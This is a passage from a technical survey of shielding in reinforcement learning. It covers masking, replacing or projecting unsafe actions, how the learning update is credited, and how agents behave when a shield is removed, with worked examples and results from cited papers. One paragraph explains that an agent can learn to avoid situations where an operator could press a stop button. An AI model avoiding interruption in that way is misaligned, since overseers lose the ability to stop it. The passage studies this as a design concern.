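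Programmers can easily overlook this last mask, because the agent behaves safely without it. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows the consequence with a small example. An agent first chooses between an upper and a lower branch. The lower branch earns 2 points. The upper branch leads to a fork, where an unsafe path earns 3 points and a safe one earns 1.

Ordinary Q-learning gives the upper branch a value of 3, so the agent takes it. If a mask then blocks the unsafe path only when the agent chooses actions, the agent stays safe but gets only 1 point. If the update also uses the mask, the upper branch has a value of 1, so the agent correctly takes the lower branch and gets 2 points, the most it can safely get.

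In this example the agent has learned the value of the unsafe path before the mask takes effect. If the mask applies from the start of training, the blocked action's entry keeps its initial value. In the three-cell corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose all entries start at 2 and the mask blocks moving up from cell 1. If the update still includes that entry, moving up from cell 2 is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, and moving up from cell 3 is worth $0.9 \times 1.8 = 1.62$. Moving down from cell 3 to the goal is worth only 1. An agent that follows these values walks away from the goal and then moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever. More training can't help, because the agent never takes the blocked action and so never corrects its entry. With a neural network, the untried action's value depends on how the network generalises, so it may be too high even if the programmer did not intend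 it.

In larger versions of their example, Kalweit and colleagues also compared using the mask in the update with giving an infinitely large penalty for entering an unsafe state. The masked version needed 25 per cent fewer samples with one distracting branch and up to 90 per cent fewer with ten.

They then trained agents to change lanes on a simulated motorway, using 500,000 recorded steps of random driving. The rules required safe lane changes, keeping right where possible and, for comfort, no more than two lane changes in ten seconds. Over ten training runs, the agent that used the mask in its learning update drove close to the desired speed and never broke a rule. The agent that used the mask only when choosing actions stayed in its first lane in every run. Both agents learned from the same data, so safer or longer training episodes do not explain the difference.

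When actions are continuous, a program can't compare every safe action to find the maximum. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) instead samples actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$ from an existing policy that stays within a safe set, and uses

$$r + \gamma\lambda \ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{Q(s',a_i)/\lambda}\Big)$$

as the target for the update. With a small $\lambda$, this is close to the highest sampled value, and with a large one it is close to the average. The method adds a little random noise to the existing policy's actions, so a sampled action can still fall slightly outside the safe set. The agent doesn't execute these samples, but they can affect its values.

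### Masking continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so there is no list of scores from which to delete the unsafe ones. Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the whole range of actions to fit the safe range. Suppose a car can steer by up to 40 degrees in either direction, but only angles up to 20 degrees are safe at its current speed. The program halves every angle, so 30 degrees becomes 15, and 10 becomes 5 even though 10 was already safe. The method requires both ranges to have the same centre. If actions have several dimensions, it also requires the safe set to be a box, which may leave out many safe combinations.

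Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extend masking to other convex sets in three ways:

- The ray mask moves each action along a straight line towards the centre $c$ of the safe set. If $\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)$ and $\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)$ are the distances from $c$ to the edges of the full and safe sets in the direction of $a$, the executed action is $c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}(a-c)$.
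- The generator mask works for zonotopes, which are shapes made by adding up line segments, such as a regular hexagon. The agent chooses a number between −1 and 1 for each segment, and the program adds the scaled segments to the centre.
- The distributional mask cuts off the part of the policy's probability distribution that lies outside the safe set and rescales the rest, as a mask does for a list of actions.

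The ray mask needs no change to the policy gradient. It maps different original actions $a$ to different safe actions, so the executed action's log-probability is $\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ plus a correction for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes the space around $a$. The correction depends on the shape of the safe set but not on the parameters $\theta$, so it drops out of the gradient. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the safe set does not have to be convex, only star-shaped, which means that the straight line from the centre to any safe action stays within the set.

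The distributional mask does change the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi'_\theta(a\mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log \int_{A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \pi_\theta(b\mid s)\,db$$

The integral is the continuous version of $Z(s)$. Stolz and colleagues could not compute its gradient for zonotopes, so they treated it as a constant. This is the same mistake as sampling with a mask and updating without it, and they acknowledge that it introduces a bias.

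The bias can reverse an update. Suppose the policy's steering angle has a normal distribution with a mean of 30 degrees and a standard deviation of 10, and the mask cuts the distribution off at 20. The executed angles then average about 14.7 degrees. If the car steers by 18 degrees and does better than usual, the correct gradient raises the mean so that the agent steers more sharply. But the gradient without the second term lowers the mean because 18 is less than 30.

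Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with PPO on four tasks, with ten seeds each. In three tasks, the agent had to steer around an obstacle or stabilise a quadrotor, and the mask permitted only safe actions. The masked agents started with much higher rewards than unmasked PPO and usually converged faster. On the obstacle task, the final average return was −71 for unmasked PPO, −20 for the ray mask, −14 for the distributional mask and 19 for the generator mask.

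In the fourth task, a simulated walking robot had to stay within a power limit, and any violation ended the episode. More than 92 per cent of the possible actions exceeded the limit, so unmasked PPO learned almost nothing and had a return of about 1. PPO reached about 1,940 with the ray mask and about 1,440 with the generator mask. Without the power limit, unmasked PPO did slightly better than PPO with the ray mask, which again shows that early endings caused much of unmasked PPO's difficulty. The researchers left out the distributional mask because it would have made training about 170 times slower.

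Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, later showed how to compute the missing term. They calculate it exactly when the safe set is a box and the normal distribution treats each dimension separately. For other convex sets, they approximate the term using the largest box inside the set, the smallest box containing the set, or a mixture of the two. They also correct the entropy bonus.

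They trained PPO and SAC on two obstacle tasks and a quadrotor task, with ten runs per method. Without the correction, the agents made little or no progress on the obstacle tasks. On the quadrotor task with box-shaped safe sets, uncorrected PPO improved at first and then failed, and uncorrected SAC did not learn. The corrected versions usually did much better. The exception was the quadrotor task with safe sets that were not boxes, where uncorrected PPO did slightly better than the approximations.

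These failures are more severe than in the 2024 study, where agents using the uncorrected distributional mask learned reasonably well. The tasks differed, and in 2024 the researchers tuned the settings separately for each mask, while in 2025 they tuned them for PPO and SAC without masks and reused those settings with masks. Tuning for each mask may therefore hide part of the bias.

A more accurate correction did not always work better either. In a separate numerical test, the box around the safe set gave the least accurate estimates of the integral in more than two dimensions, but in training it often led to the highest returns. Stolz and colleagues suspect that the estimates become numerically unstable when the safe set contains very little of the policy's probability, and that slightly overestimating the integral helps prevent this.

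## Replacing or projecting unsafe actions and its effect on learning

With replacement and projection, the shield may execute a different action from the one the agent proposed. The learning update can then credit the result to either action, and what the agent learns from that choice depends on the algorithm. Projection also hides information from the agent, because many proposed actions can lead to the same executed action.

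### Crediting the proposal or the executed action

In the scheme of Alshiekh and colleagues, the program always assigns the executed action the reward that followed it. It can assign the rejected action the same reward or a negative reward as punishment. A program could also leave the rejected action's value unchanged.

In the corridor example, where the shield turns "up" into "down" in cell 1 and moving down is worth 0.81, the value that Q-learning finds for "up" depends on the rule:

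| Rule for the rejected proposal | Value of "up" in cell 1 | What the agent proposes there |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward as the executed action | 0.81 | Up or down, with no preference |
| Punishment of −0.5 in place of the reward | 0.31 | Down |
| No update | Its initial value | Up, if the initial value was above 0.81 |

Without ever falling, the agent learns from the punishment to stop proposing "up", but it has no reason to stop if "up" earns the same reward as the action that replaces it. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still include unsafe actions, so they would keep the shield on in either case.

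If the program doesn't update the value of the proposed action, the agent never corrects an initial estimate that is too high. The same problem occurs with an incomplete mask in Q-learning.

Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent propose a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. This can lead to better substitutes than proposing a single action. Suppose an agent rates three actions at 5, 4 and 1, and the first is unsafe. If the agent proposes only that action, the shield picks an arbitrary safe substitute, which may be the worst of the three. If the agent proposes the first two in order, the shield executes the action rated 4.

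If the agent ranks several actions and the program also credits the reward to every rejected proposal, the value of an unsafe action depends on which actions the agent listed after it, and those change as the agent learns. In the larger grid world, ranking three actions led to the best route only when there were no punishments.

On-policy methods such as REINFORCE need more care than Q-learning. Suppose an agent proposes an unsafe action with probability 0.8 and each of two safe actions with probability 0.1. The shield always replaces the unsafe action with the first safe one. Every episode lasts one step and gives a reward of −1 regardless of the action, so on average the policy should not change.

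If REINFORCE credits the proposals, the updates average zero. If it credits the executed actions, the first safe action appears in 90 per cent of the records and receives most of the penalty. The average update then lowers that action's score by 0.8 and raises the unsafe action's score by 0.8, so the agent learns to propose the unsafe action more often. If every episode earned 1 point instead, the agent would learn to propose it less often, which would be equally unjustified. As with inconsistent masking, an exact baseline would remove the error on average.

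Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect the proposed action to suit on-policy algorithms and the executed action to suit off-policy ones. They distinguish four kinds of training record, which they call learning tuples:

- The "naive" tuple contains the proposed action and the reward that followed.
- The "adaption penalty" tuple is the same, but subtracts a penalty if the shield intervened.
- The "safe action" tuple contains the executed action and the reward.
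- The "both" option stores a penalty record for the proposal and an ordinary record for the executed action.

### Learning as if nobody had intervened

The choice of what to record also determines whether an agent learns to avoid interventions that reduce its reward. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route through a hall or a long route around it. In the hall, the robot earns 10 points if it drives on and 2 if it turns back, and an operator makes it turn back on half of its visits. The robot always earns 7 points on the long route. Ignoring discounting, it averages 6 points in the hall, so the long route is better as long as the operator keeps intervening.

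Q-learning that credits executed actions assigns a value of 10 to driving on and 2 to turning back. The value of entering the hall is the maximum of these, 10, so the robot keeps choosing the hall, which would be best if nobody ever intervened. Q-learning that credits proposed actions assigns a value of 6 to driving on, because half of those proposals end with the robot turning back. The robot then takes the long route.

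SARSA, which Alshiekh and colleagues used alongside Q-learning in the water tank, uses the value of the next action where Q-learning uses the maximum. If the program takes the executed action as the next action, the hall has an average value of 6 and the robot avoids it. If the program credits executed actions but takes the robot's own proposal as the next action, the hall has a value of 10 once the robot has learned to propose driving on. REINFORCE compares the returns that followed each choice of route, so it favours the long route.

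The better behaviour depends on why the operator intervenes. If the interventions are permanent, the robot that adapts to them earns 7 points instead of 6. But if the operator is there only during training, that robot has learned a detour it won't need. Adapting can also be dangerous when the override is a stop button, because the agent may learn to avoid situations where someone could press it. Researchers call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do.

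Q-learning can ignore the operator in this example only because the robot sometimes gets to drive on. If a shield blocks an action every time, no algorithm can learn the action's value from experience.

### Proposals the learner cannot tell apart

Projection creates a further difficulty for continuous actions. Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, only actions up to 0.3 are safe, and the best action is 0.1. An episode lasts one step, and executing $x$ earns $-(x-0.1)^2$. The shield executes any larger proposal as 0.3, so the value of proposing $a$ is

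$$Q(a) = -\big(\min(a,\,0.3) - 0.1\big)^2$$

Proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 both have a value of −0.04. An agent that follows the slope of this function can get from 0.2 to 0.1, but at 0.5 the slope is zero, so the agent keeps proposing 0.5 and executing 0.3, although a better action exists well inside the safe range.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this effect action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). When actions have several dimensions, the agent loses information only about the direction in which the shield pushes its proposals. Suppose an action consists of two numbers, and the first must stay below 0.3 while the second is unrestricted. An agent that proposes (0.5, 0.8) can still learn whether to change the second number. At a corner of the safe set, where two limits apply at once, it may learn nothing about either number.

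An agent that samples its actions can escape if some of its samples are safe. If it samples from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 2 per cent of the samples fall below 0.3, but with a mean of 0.9 only about one in a billion does.

If the best safe action lies on the boundary, the loss does no harm while the shield is on. If the unrestricted optimum were 0.5 instead of 0.1, an agent that proposed anything above 0.3 would already be executing the best safe action.

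### The shield in the environment or in the policy

A designer who uses projection can treat the shield as part of the environment or as part of the policy. Markgraf and colleagues compare the two approaches for actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic).

If the shield belongs to the environment, the critic estimates the value of each proposal, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. If the shield belongs to the policy, the critic estimates the value of each executed action. The program then has to calculate how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. Writing $\Phi(s,a)$ for the projected action and $\pi_\theta(s)$ for the proposal of a deterministic policy, the gradient of the shielded policy is

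$$\nabla_\theta\, \Phi\big(s,\pi_\theta(s)\big) = \nabla_a \Phi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)$$

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best attainable return is the same for both designs. In both, the agent proposes an action, the shield projects it and the environment responds. The designs differ only in whether the shield counts as part of the agent or part of the environment. Every safe action is available in both, since the agent can propose it directly. The result resembles the theorem about perfect shields, but it does not show how well an algorithm will learn.

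For some algorithms there is no difference in learning either. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) uses a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only the values of states. Neither the critic's estimates nor the observed rewards depend on whether the program treats the proposal or the projected action as the action taken. Markgraf and colleagues show that, from the same starting point, both designs produce identical updates at every step.

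The designs differ for deterministic policies because aliasing enters the gradient in different places. In the number-line example, an exact critic for proposals is flat above 0.3, so its slope at 0.5 is zero. A critic for executed actions has a slope of −0.4 at 0.3, which is useful because a smaller action would be better. But $\min(a, 0.3)$ does not change when $a$ moves slightly away from 0.5, so the chain rule multiplies −0.4 by zero. With several action dimensions, the matrix $\nabla_a \Phi$ loses rank, so it maps some directions of change to zero.

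Markgraf and colleagues argue that the problem is worse when the shield is in the policy, because the zero gradient then comes from the exact geometry of the projection and is always there. When the shield is in the environment, a perfect critic would give a zero gradient, but a learned critic is approximate, and its errors may leave a slope for the agent to follow.

### Penalising the correction

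A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, $w\,\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2$. On the number line with $w = 1$, the value of proposing 0.5 falls from −0.04 to −0.08, and the value of proposing 0.9 falls to −0.40. The value now increases as the proposed action gets closer to the safe range.

A constant penalty for every correction would not have this effect, because it would lower the values of 0.5 and 0.9 by the same amount and leave the function flat between them. It can still help agents that choose from a list of actions or sample widely enough to compare safe with unsafe proposals.

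When the shield is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the gradient that the projection cancels. Markgraf and colleagues therefore test two alternatives. The first is an additional loss that pulls each proposed action towards its projection. This loss has no effect once the action reaches the boundary of the safe set, and it ignores corrections that the action will make necessary later. The second, which they introduce, is a separate critic that predicts the sum of future penalties for each proposed action. Its gradient does not pass through the projection.

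They tested these methods on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, hovering a simulated quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows returns averaged over seven training runs with TD3, an algorithm that trains a deterministic policy. For each remedy, it shows the result with the best of four weights between 0.1 and 2.

| Method | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Obstacles | Building |
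|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield in environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| Shield in environment, penalty in reward | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Shield in policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| Shield in policy, additional loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| Shield in policy, penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the shield in the policy did clearly worse than putting it in the environment on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. Both remedies improved it on every task. Based on statistical tests, Markgraf and colleagues conclude that at least one of the improved versions always matched or outperformed the penalised agent with the shield in the environment. However, the returns varied a lot, with standard deviations of around 20 points on the obstacle task.

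The additional loss worked best on tasks with obstacles, where the shortest route passes close to them and the best safe action usually lies on the boundary of the safe set. The penalty critic worked better on the other tasks, where the best action is more often inside the set.

Putting the shield in the policy also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, because the program has to differentiate through an optimisation problem. This was hardest for the quadrotor and the building. With the shield in the environment, the penalty added almost no time.

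### When learning stops completely

Aliasing can also stop learning when the shield is in the environment. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) trained SAC agents on two versions of CartPole, with five runs on each. Their shield predicts the next state with a learned model and changes the action only as much as needed to meet its safety condition. The critic estimated the values of the actions the agent proposed.

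Four of the ten runs never learned. Their returns were between 8 and 32, while the other six reached about 136. In one of the failed runs, the shield mapped 55 per cent of the action range to a single executed action. The critic's estimates differed by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run. The actor therefore had almost no gradient to follow, and it kept proposing actions that gave the critic no new information.

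This result limits the argument that errors in the critic protect the agent. Those errors may help if the critic has already learned how some actions differ. If most early proposals lead to the same result, the critic can learn to assign similar values even to actions that the shield would not have changed.

A correction penalty with a weight of 0.3 brought all four failed runs to returns of 134 to 137 without violations, and the successful runs did no worse than before. With a weight of 1, one of the failed runs recovered only partially.

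Kushwaha and Biron also tried training the critic on executed actions, while still training the actor to propose the action with the highest estimated value. On the number line, this critic would only have data up to 0.3, so its value for a proposal of 0.9 would be an extrapolation that training would not correct. This version matched the original on seven of eight tasks, but on CartPole one of ten runs failed even with the penalty. Training also took about six times as long, because the program had to run the shield for every action used in the critic's targets.

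Using a critic for executed actions differs from putting the shield in the policy. With the shield in the policy, the program projects each proposed action before the critic evaluates it, so the critic only has to evaluate safe actions. Mixing the two designs keeps the projection out of the actor's gradient, but the actor then relies on values that the critic has never learned.

### Does the penalty change the policy?

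In principle, a correction penalty of any size leaves the best executed behaviour unchanged. Any policy can be changed to propose the actions the shield would have executed. The agent then visits the same states and earns the same rewards, but incurs no penalty because the shield has nothing to correct. The highest achievable return is therefore the same with or without the penalty. A penalty for crashing can change the best behaviour, because the agent may have to give up reward to avoid crashing.

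This argument holds only if the agent can propose exactly the action that is executed and has access to the information the shield uses, and these conditions often fail.

An agent that samples from a normal distribution cannot place all its proposals exactly on the boundary. Suppose that actions up to 0.3 are safe, the reward equals the executed action, and the agent's standard deviation is fixed at 0.1. The best safe action is then 0.3. Without a penalty for corrections, the agent loses nothing by raising its mean far above 0.3, since the shield corrects every unsafe proposal. With a penalty, the best mean is about 0.39 for a weight of 1, 0.28 for a weight of 10 and 0.17 for a weight of 100. A heavy penalty thus makes the agent keep its mean below the boundary, even though the shield would block any unsafe action. This shift would disappear if the agent could reduce its standard deviation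 to zero.

The penalty can also change the policy if the shield has information that the agent lacks. Suppose a robot's direct route earns an average of 6 points and a detour earns 5. A quarter of the time, something the robot can't detect makes the shield reject a move on the direct route. With a penalty of 5 points per rejection, the direct route is worth $6 - 0.25 \times 5 = 4.75$, so the robot takes the detour. It can't avoid the penalty by proposing the shield's substitute action, because it can't predict when the shield will intervene.

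Even where both conditions hold, a penalty can disrupt learning. The experiments of Markgraf and colleagues with the shield in the environment include helpful and harmful cases:

| Task and algorithm | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, A2C | −177.1 | −32.9 | −24.6 | −114.2 | −156.4 |
| Pendulum, TD3 | −11.5 | −13.2 | −29.3 | −23.3 | −45.5 |
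| Quadrotor, TD3 | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
| Obstacles, A2C | −19.5 | −22.0 | −41.3 | −50.2 | −56.1 |
| Building, TD3 | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.0 | −23.1 | −20.9 |

On the pendulum task, A2C did well only when the penalty was added with a small weight. Once trained, TD3 needed only about one correction from the shield in 100 episodes on that task, so a penalty had little to improve, and it lowered TD3's return at every weight. TD3 adds random noise to its actions during training, and the penalty for the resulting corrections may have taught the agent to be too cautious.

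With TD3 on the building task, a penalty weight of 1 reduced the number of corrections per episode from about 17 to zero, but the return fell too. With A2C, the same penalty reduced corrections and the return improved slightly, so avoiding corrections does not necessarily lower the return.

On the obstacle task, a penalty weight of 1 raised A2C's corrections from 57 to 100 per episode, the opposite of the intended effect, and the return fell sharply. A more cautious agent would have needed fewer corrections, so learning must have failed. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results on this task to the difficulty of balancing safety against performance. When a good weight is hard to find, they recommend placing the shield in the environment, without a penalty, as a strong starting point.

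### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three ways of blocking actions on a pendulum and on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used the same safe set for every method and trained five algorithms: TD3, SAC, deep Q-learning, and versions of PPO for discrete and continuous actions. They trained each combination ten times, so every average over the algorithms covers 50 runs.

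All the shielded agents stayed safe throughout training, while the unshielded ones still violated the constraints after they had converged. The shielded agents started with higher rewards and converged about as fast or faster. The differences between the methods were clearer on the quadrotor, the harder task.

On average, replacement by a random safe action earned more reward than projection or masking when the agents learned from the naive tuple. The shield also corrected agents trained with replacement less often than those trained with projection. Although projection changes each proposed action as little as possible, it may have done worse because it repeatedly executes actions on the boundary of the safe set, so the agent sees little of the interior. Another possible reason is that boundary actions often led to states with few safe actions, where Krasowski and colleagues observed that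 a few more unsafe proposals soon left very few.

In the number line example, whether projection or random replacement earns more reward depends on where the best action lies. If the best action is 0.1, an agent stuck at 0.5 earns −0.04 with projection. With random replacement from the safe range, it earns −0.01 on average, because many of the substitutes are closer to 0.1 than the projected action is. But if the best action is 0.5, the same agent earns −0.04 with projection and an average of −0.13 with random replacement. Both of the benchmark's tasks reward the agent for staying near a balanced position in the middle of the safe set, which favours replacement.

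With both replacement and projection, agents earned the highest reward and needed the fewest corrections when training included an adaption penalty, which lowers the reward whenever an action is corrected. On average, these agents outperformed unshielded ones, and a constant penalty was enough. Training on the executed actions helped with projection but hurt with replacement, possibly because a random substitute is often an action the agent's own policy would rarely choose. The harm was clearest with PPO, which is on-policy. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using a penalty where possible and training on executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

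They advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable controller. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, so the program needed a fallback. Replacing unsafe actions with those of a fail-safe controller was easier to implement, and it was among the best methods in the benchmark when combined with a penalty. Replacement needs only one safe action in each state, whereas masking needs the whole set of safe actions.

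The benchmark is less informative about masking. For continuous actions, it masked by shrinking the whole action range, which is restrictive, so the ranking might change with the later masks of Stolz and colleagues. For discrete actions, Krasowski and colleagues found masking effective and easy to implement.

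## What happens when the shield is removed or added after training

Most of the agents described so far had the same shield in training and testing. A designer may want to remove the shield after training because it takes computing time, blocks too much or needs information that only the simulator provides. A designer may also want to add a shield to an agent that trained without one, before the agent controls a real machine. Either change can lower the agent's reward, because the agent then acts in a different environment from the one it learned in.

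### What a shielded agent does not learn

An agent trained with a mask never tries the blocked actions. In a Q-learning table, those actions keep their initial values, which can determine what the agent does once the mask is removed, as in the corridor example. In a neural network, a blocked action's score can also change during training, because updates in states where the action is allowed affect its score in states where it is blocked.

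In the version of the ledge where the agent must step off in cell 10 to reach a platform, a mask could block stepping off in the other nine cells. As the agent learns, the score for stepping off in cell 10 rises, say from 0 to 3. If the network represents cells 9 and 10 similarly, the score might also rise to 2.4 in cell 9, where the mask keeps the agent from stepping off and learning that it is a mistake. If moving forward has a score of 3 and staying has a score of 0, the agent would step off in 34 per cent of its visits to cell 9 once the mask is removed. This is the reverse of the suppression effect, in which bad experience with an action spreads to a state where the agent needs it.

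Masked training does little to prevent such drift. Zabounidis and colleagues point out that the mask determines which actions are valid, so training does not push the network to distinguish the relevant states.

An agent that trained with replacement may be no better prepared, because its unsafe proposals can look as good as their substitutes.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that a designer may discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy. This works if the environment is small enough to list the action the shielded agent takes in every state. The list contains only permitted actions, so following it is as safe as using the shield. Removing the shield doesn't work for a network that still has untrained scores for the blocked actions.

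### Removing a mask

Huang and Ontañón tested the µRTS agents they had trained with a mask without it, in games of at most 200 steps. The table shows the agents' average return and how often they tried to command an invalid unit.

| Map | Return with mask | Return without mask | Invalid unit choices per game, without mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 81 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 137 |
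| 16×16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 166 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 151 |

The agents had still learned a lot about which units to command. On the largest map, they made about 49 valid choices in a full-length game, while random choices would produce fewer than one. On the three larger maps, they also earned far more reward than agents trained with penalties instead of a mask, but on the smallest map, the agents trained with the best penalty earned more.

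The number of blocked actions may explain why the loss was greater on larger maps. Suppose the right map cell has a score of 5 and every other cell has a score of 0. Without the mask, the agent picks the right cell 91 per cent of the time if there are 16 cells, but only 21 per cent if there are 576. With the mask on, the other cells' scores don't affect the agent's choice, so widening the gap earns the agent no extra reward during training.

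An agent that made 81 invalid choices per game would have earned almost nothing, even on the smallest map, if each one had ended the game instead of only wasting a step.

Zabounidis and colleagues found a much larger drop. In Craftax, their strongest masked agent scored 45.6 with the true masks and −0.9 without them. In the simpler MiniHack task, the same type of agent's score fell from a nearly perfect 1.0 to 0.3. The paper lists the lower scores under predicted masks, but these agents had no trained predictor, so the drop may be partly due to arbitrary masks rather than the absence of masks.

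### Sudden and gradual removal

An agent can also keep learning after the shield is gone. Carr and colleagues trained REINFORCE agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either removed it at once or phased it out by applying it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. During the gradual removal, the agents executed more and more of their unsafe choices and experienced the consequences.

| | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
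|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

The table's caption labels these numbers as violations per episode, which can't be right because an episode contains at most one. They are probably the number of episodes with a violation, out of 5,000, averaged over the six tasks. If the second column also covers 5,000 episodes, the failure rates after learning were about 20 per cent with no shield, 10 per cent after sudden removal and 0.1 per cent after gradual removal.

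Agents whose shield was suddenly removed committed fewer violations than unshielded agents, partly because they could not commit any in the first 1,000 episodes. At the unshielded agents' average rate, they would have committed about 2,520 in the other 4,000 episodes. They committed 1,867, so the earlier shielding reduced violations by about a quarter after it was removed.

The 27 violations during gradual removal are also hard to compare with the other figures, because the shield was still blocking some actions. The 5 violations after learning are better evidence, provided the shield was fully off by then. All the agents in this test also received the set of states they might be in, which made dangerous situations easier to recognise.

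The ledge example suggests why gradual removal works better. Suppose an agent that has learned to walk to the goal would still step off in 10 per cent of its moves without a shield. If the shield is removed suddenly, the agent gets through all ten cells in only 35 per cent of episodes. If the shield still works 90 per cent of the time, the agent steps off in 1 per cent of its moves and reaches the goal in about 90 per cent of episodes, so it keeps collecting the reward while it learns from occasional falls. But it still falls, and 27 crashes may be far too many for a physical robot.

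### Teaching the agent about blocked actions

The program can also give the agent information about a blocked action without executing it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) calls such a shield "informed". Whenever the agent reaches a state where the shield blocks some actions, the program updates the value of each blocked action with a reward of −100, so the agent can learn that an action is bad without proposing it.

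They tested informed shields in a two-player version of the video game Snake. Each snake travels through a maze and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before its opponent does, without crashing into the other snake or itself. The shield blocks a turn if the risk of a collision in the near future exceeds a threshold. The agents trained with deep Q-learning for 270,000 steps.

One type of agent also earned points for winning by cutting off the other snake, which requires getting dangerously close. The table shows its average reward over 1,000 games, with the number of wins in brackets. The shield used for testing had a 1 per cent threshold.

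| Training | Tested without shield | Tested with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.1 (870) | 96.0 (913) |
| Ordinary shield | 39.1 (698) | 93.3 (906) |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 60.3 (776) | 97.5 (919) |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 45.1 (741) | 96.9 (925) |

When the agents were tested without a shield, the one that had also trained without one did best, because it had learned from its own collisions. Training with the strict informed shield closed 54 per cent of the gap between training with the ordinary shield and training without a shield, and the lenient informed shield closed 15 per cent. Results were similar for a second type of agent, which had no incentive to approach its opponent. It collided much less after training with the strict informed shield than with the ordinary one, but less still after training without a shield.

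Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties are hard to learn from because the snake receives them for actions that might cause a collision only later. Another possible reason is that a shielded snake seldom gets into the positions just before a crash, so if it makes one mistake without the shield, it may face a situation it has never had to handle.

The penalty can also be too small. If every safe route in a task loses more than 100 points, a blocked action with a value of −100 would look like the best choice.

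#### Predicting which actions are valid

Zabounidis and colleagues instead train the network to predict the mask. They add one output per action, which estimates the probability that the action is valid in the current state. During training, the true mask restricts the agent's choices and supplies the labels for the predictor. When the true mask is no longer available, the program blocks every action whose predicted probability is 0.5 or less.

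A mistake about an action that the agent would never choose does little harm. Their training method therefore gives each action a weight that depends on how much a wrong prediction would change the agent's behaviour:

$$w_a(s) = \pi(a\mid s)\,\big|\log \pi_{\text{true}}(a\mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{pred}}(a\mid s)\big|$$

Here $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is the policy with the true mask and $\pi_{\text{pred}}$ is the policy with the predicted mask. In this calculation, the program sets the scores of masked actions to −20 instead of excluding those actions, to keep the logarithms finite.

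The following results are for Craftax and the strongest of three network types, averaged over four training runs:

| Training | True masks | Predicted masks |
|---|---|---|
| Mask and weighted prediction | 48.8 | 43.2 |
| Mask and unweighted prediction | 45.0 | 21.2 |

An agent trained without any mask scored 43.9. The paper compares this with 43.2 and reports a 2 per cent loss from doing without true masks, although the two scores come from different agents. The agent with the weighted predictor lost 11 per cent of its own score when predicted masks replaced the true ones. The losses were smaller with the other two network types, at 0.1 and 1.7 points.

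Learning to predict the mask also made the network better at distinguishing between states. The correlation between its features in valid and invalid states fell to about 0.4. This may be why the agent scored higher even with true masks, at 48.8 compared with 45.6 for masking alone.

The predictor is itself a learned shield, so it doesn't remove the need for one. Its labels were 99 per cent accurate, but Craftax has 43 actions, so if errors were independent, about 35 per cent of states would have at least one wrong label. Most of those errors would be harmless in Craftax, where an invalid action usually just wastes a step. If an invalid action could destroy a robot, the designer would want the predictor to block any action whose validity was uncertain, even though this would also block more valid actions.

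#### Penalising corrections

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested whether penalizing an agent for corrections prepares it to fly without its shield. They tested each trained agent on their simulated figure-of-eight task from 100 safe starting states, with and without the shield. The last column shows how abruptly the commands changed, and lower values mean smoother flight.

| Training | Return with shield | Return without shield | Abruptness with shield |
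|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No shield, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Shield, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Shield, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Shield, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Shield, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

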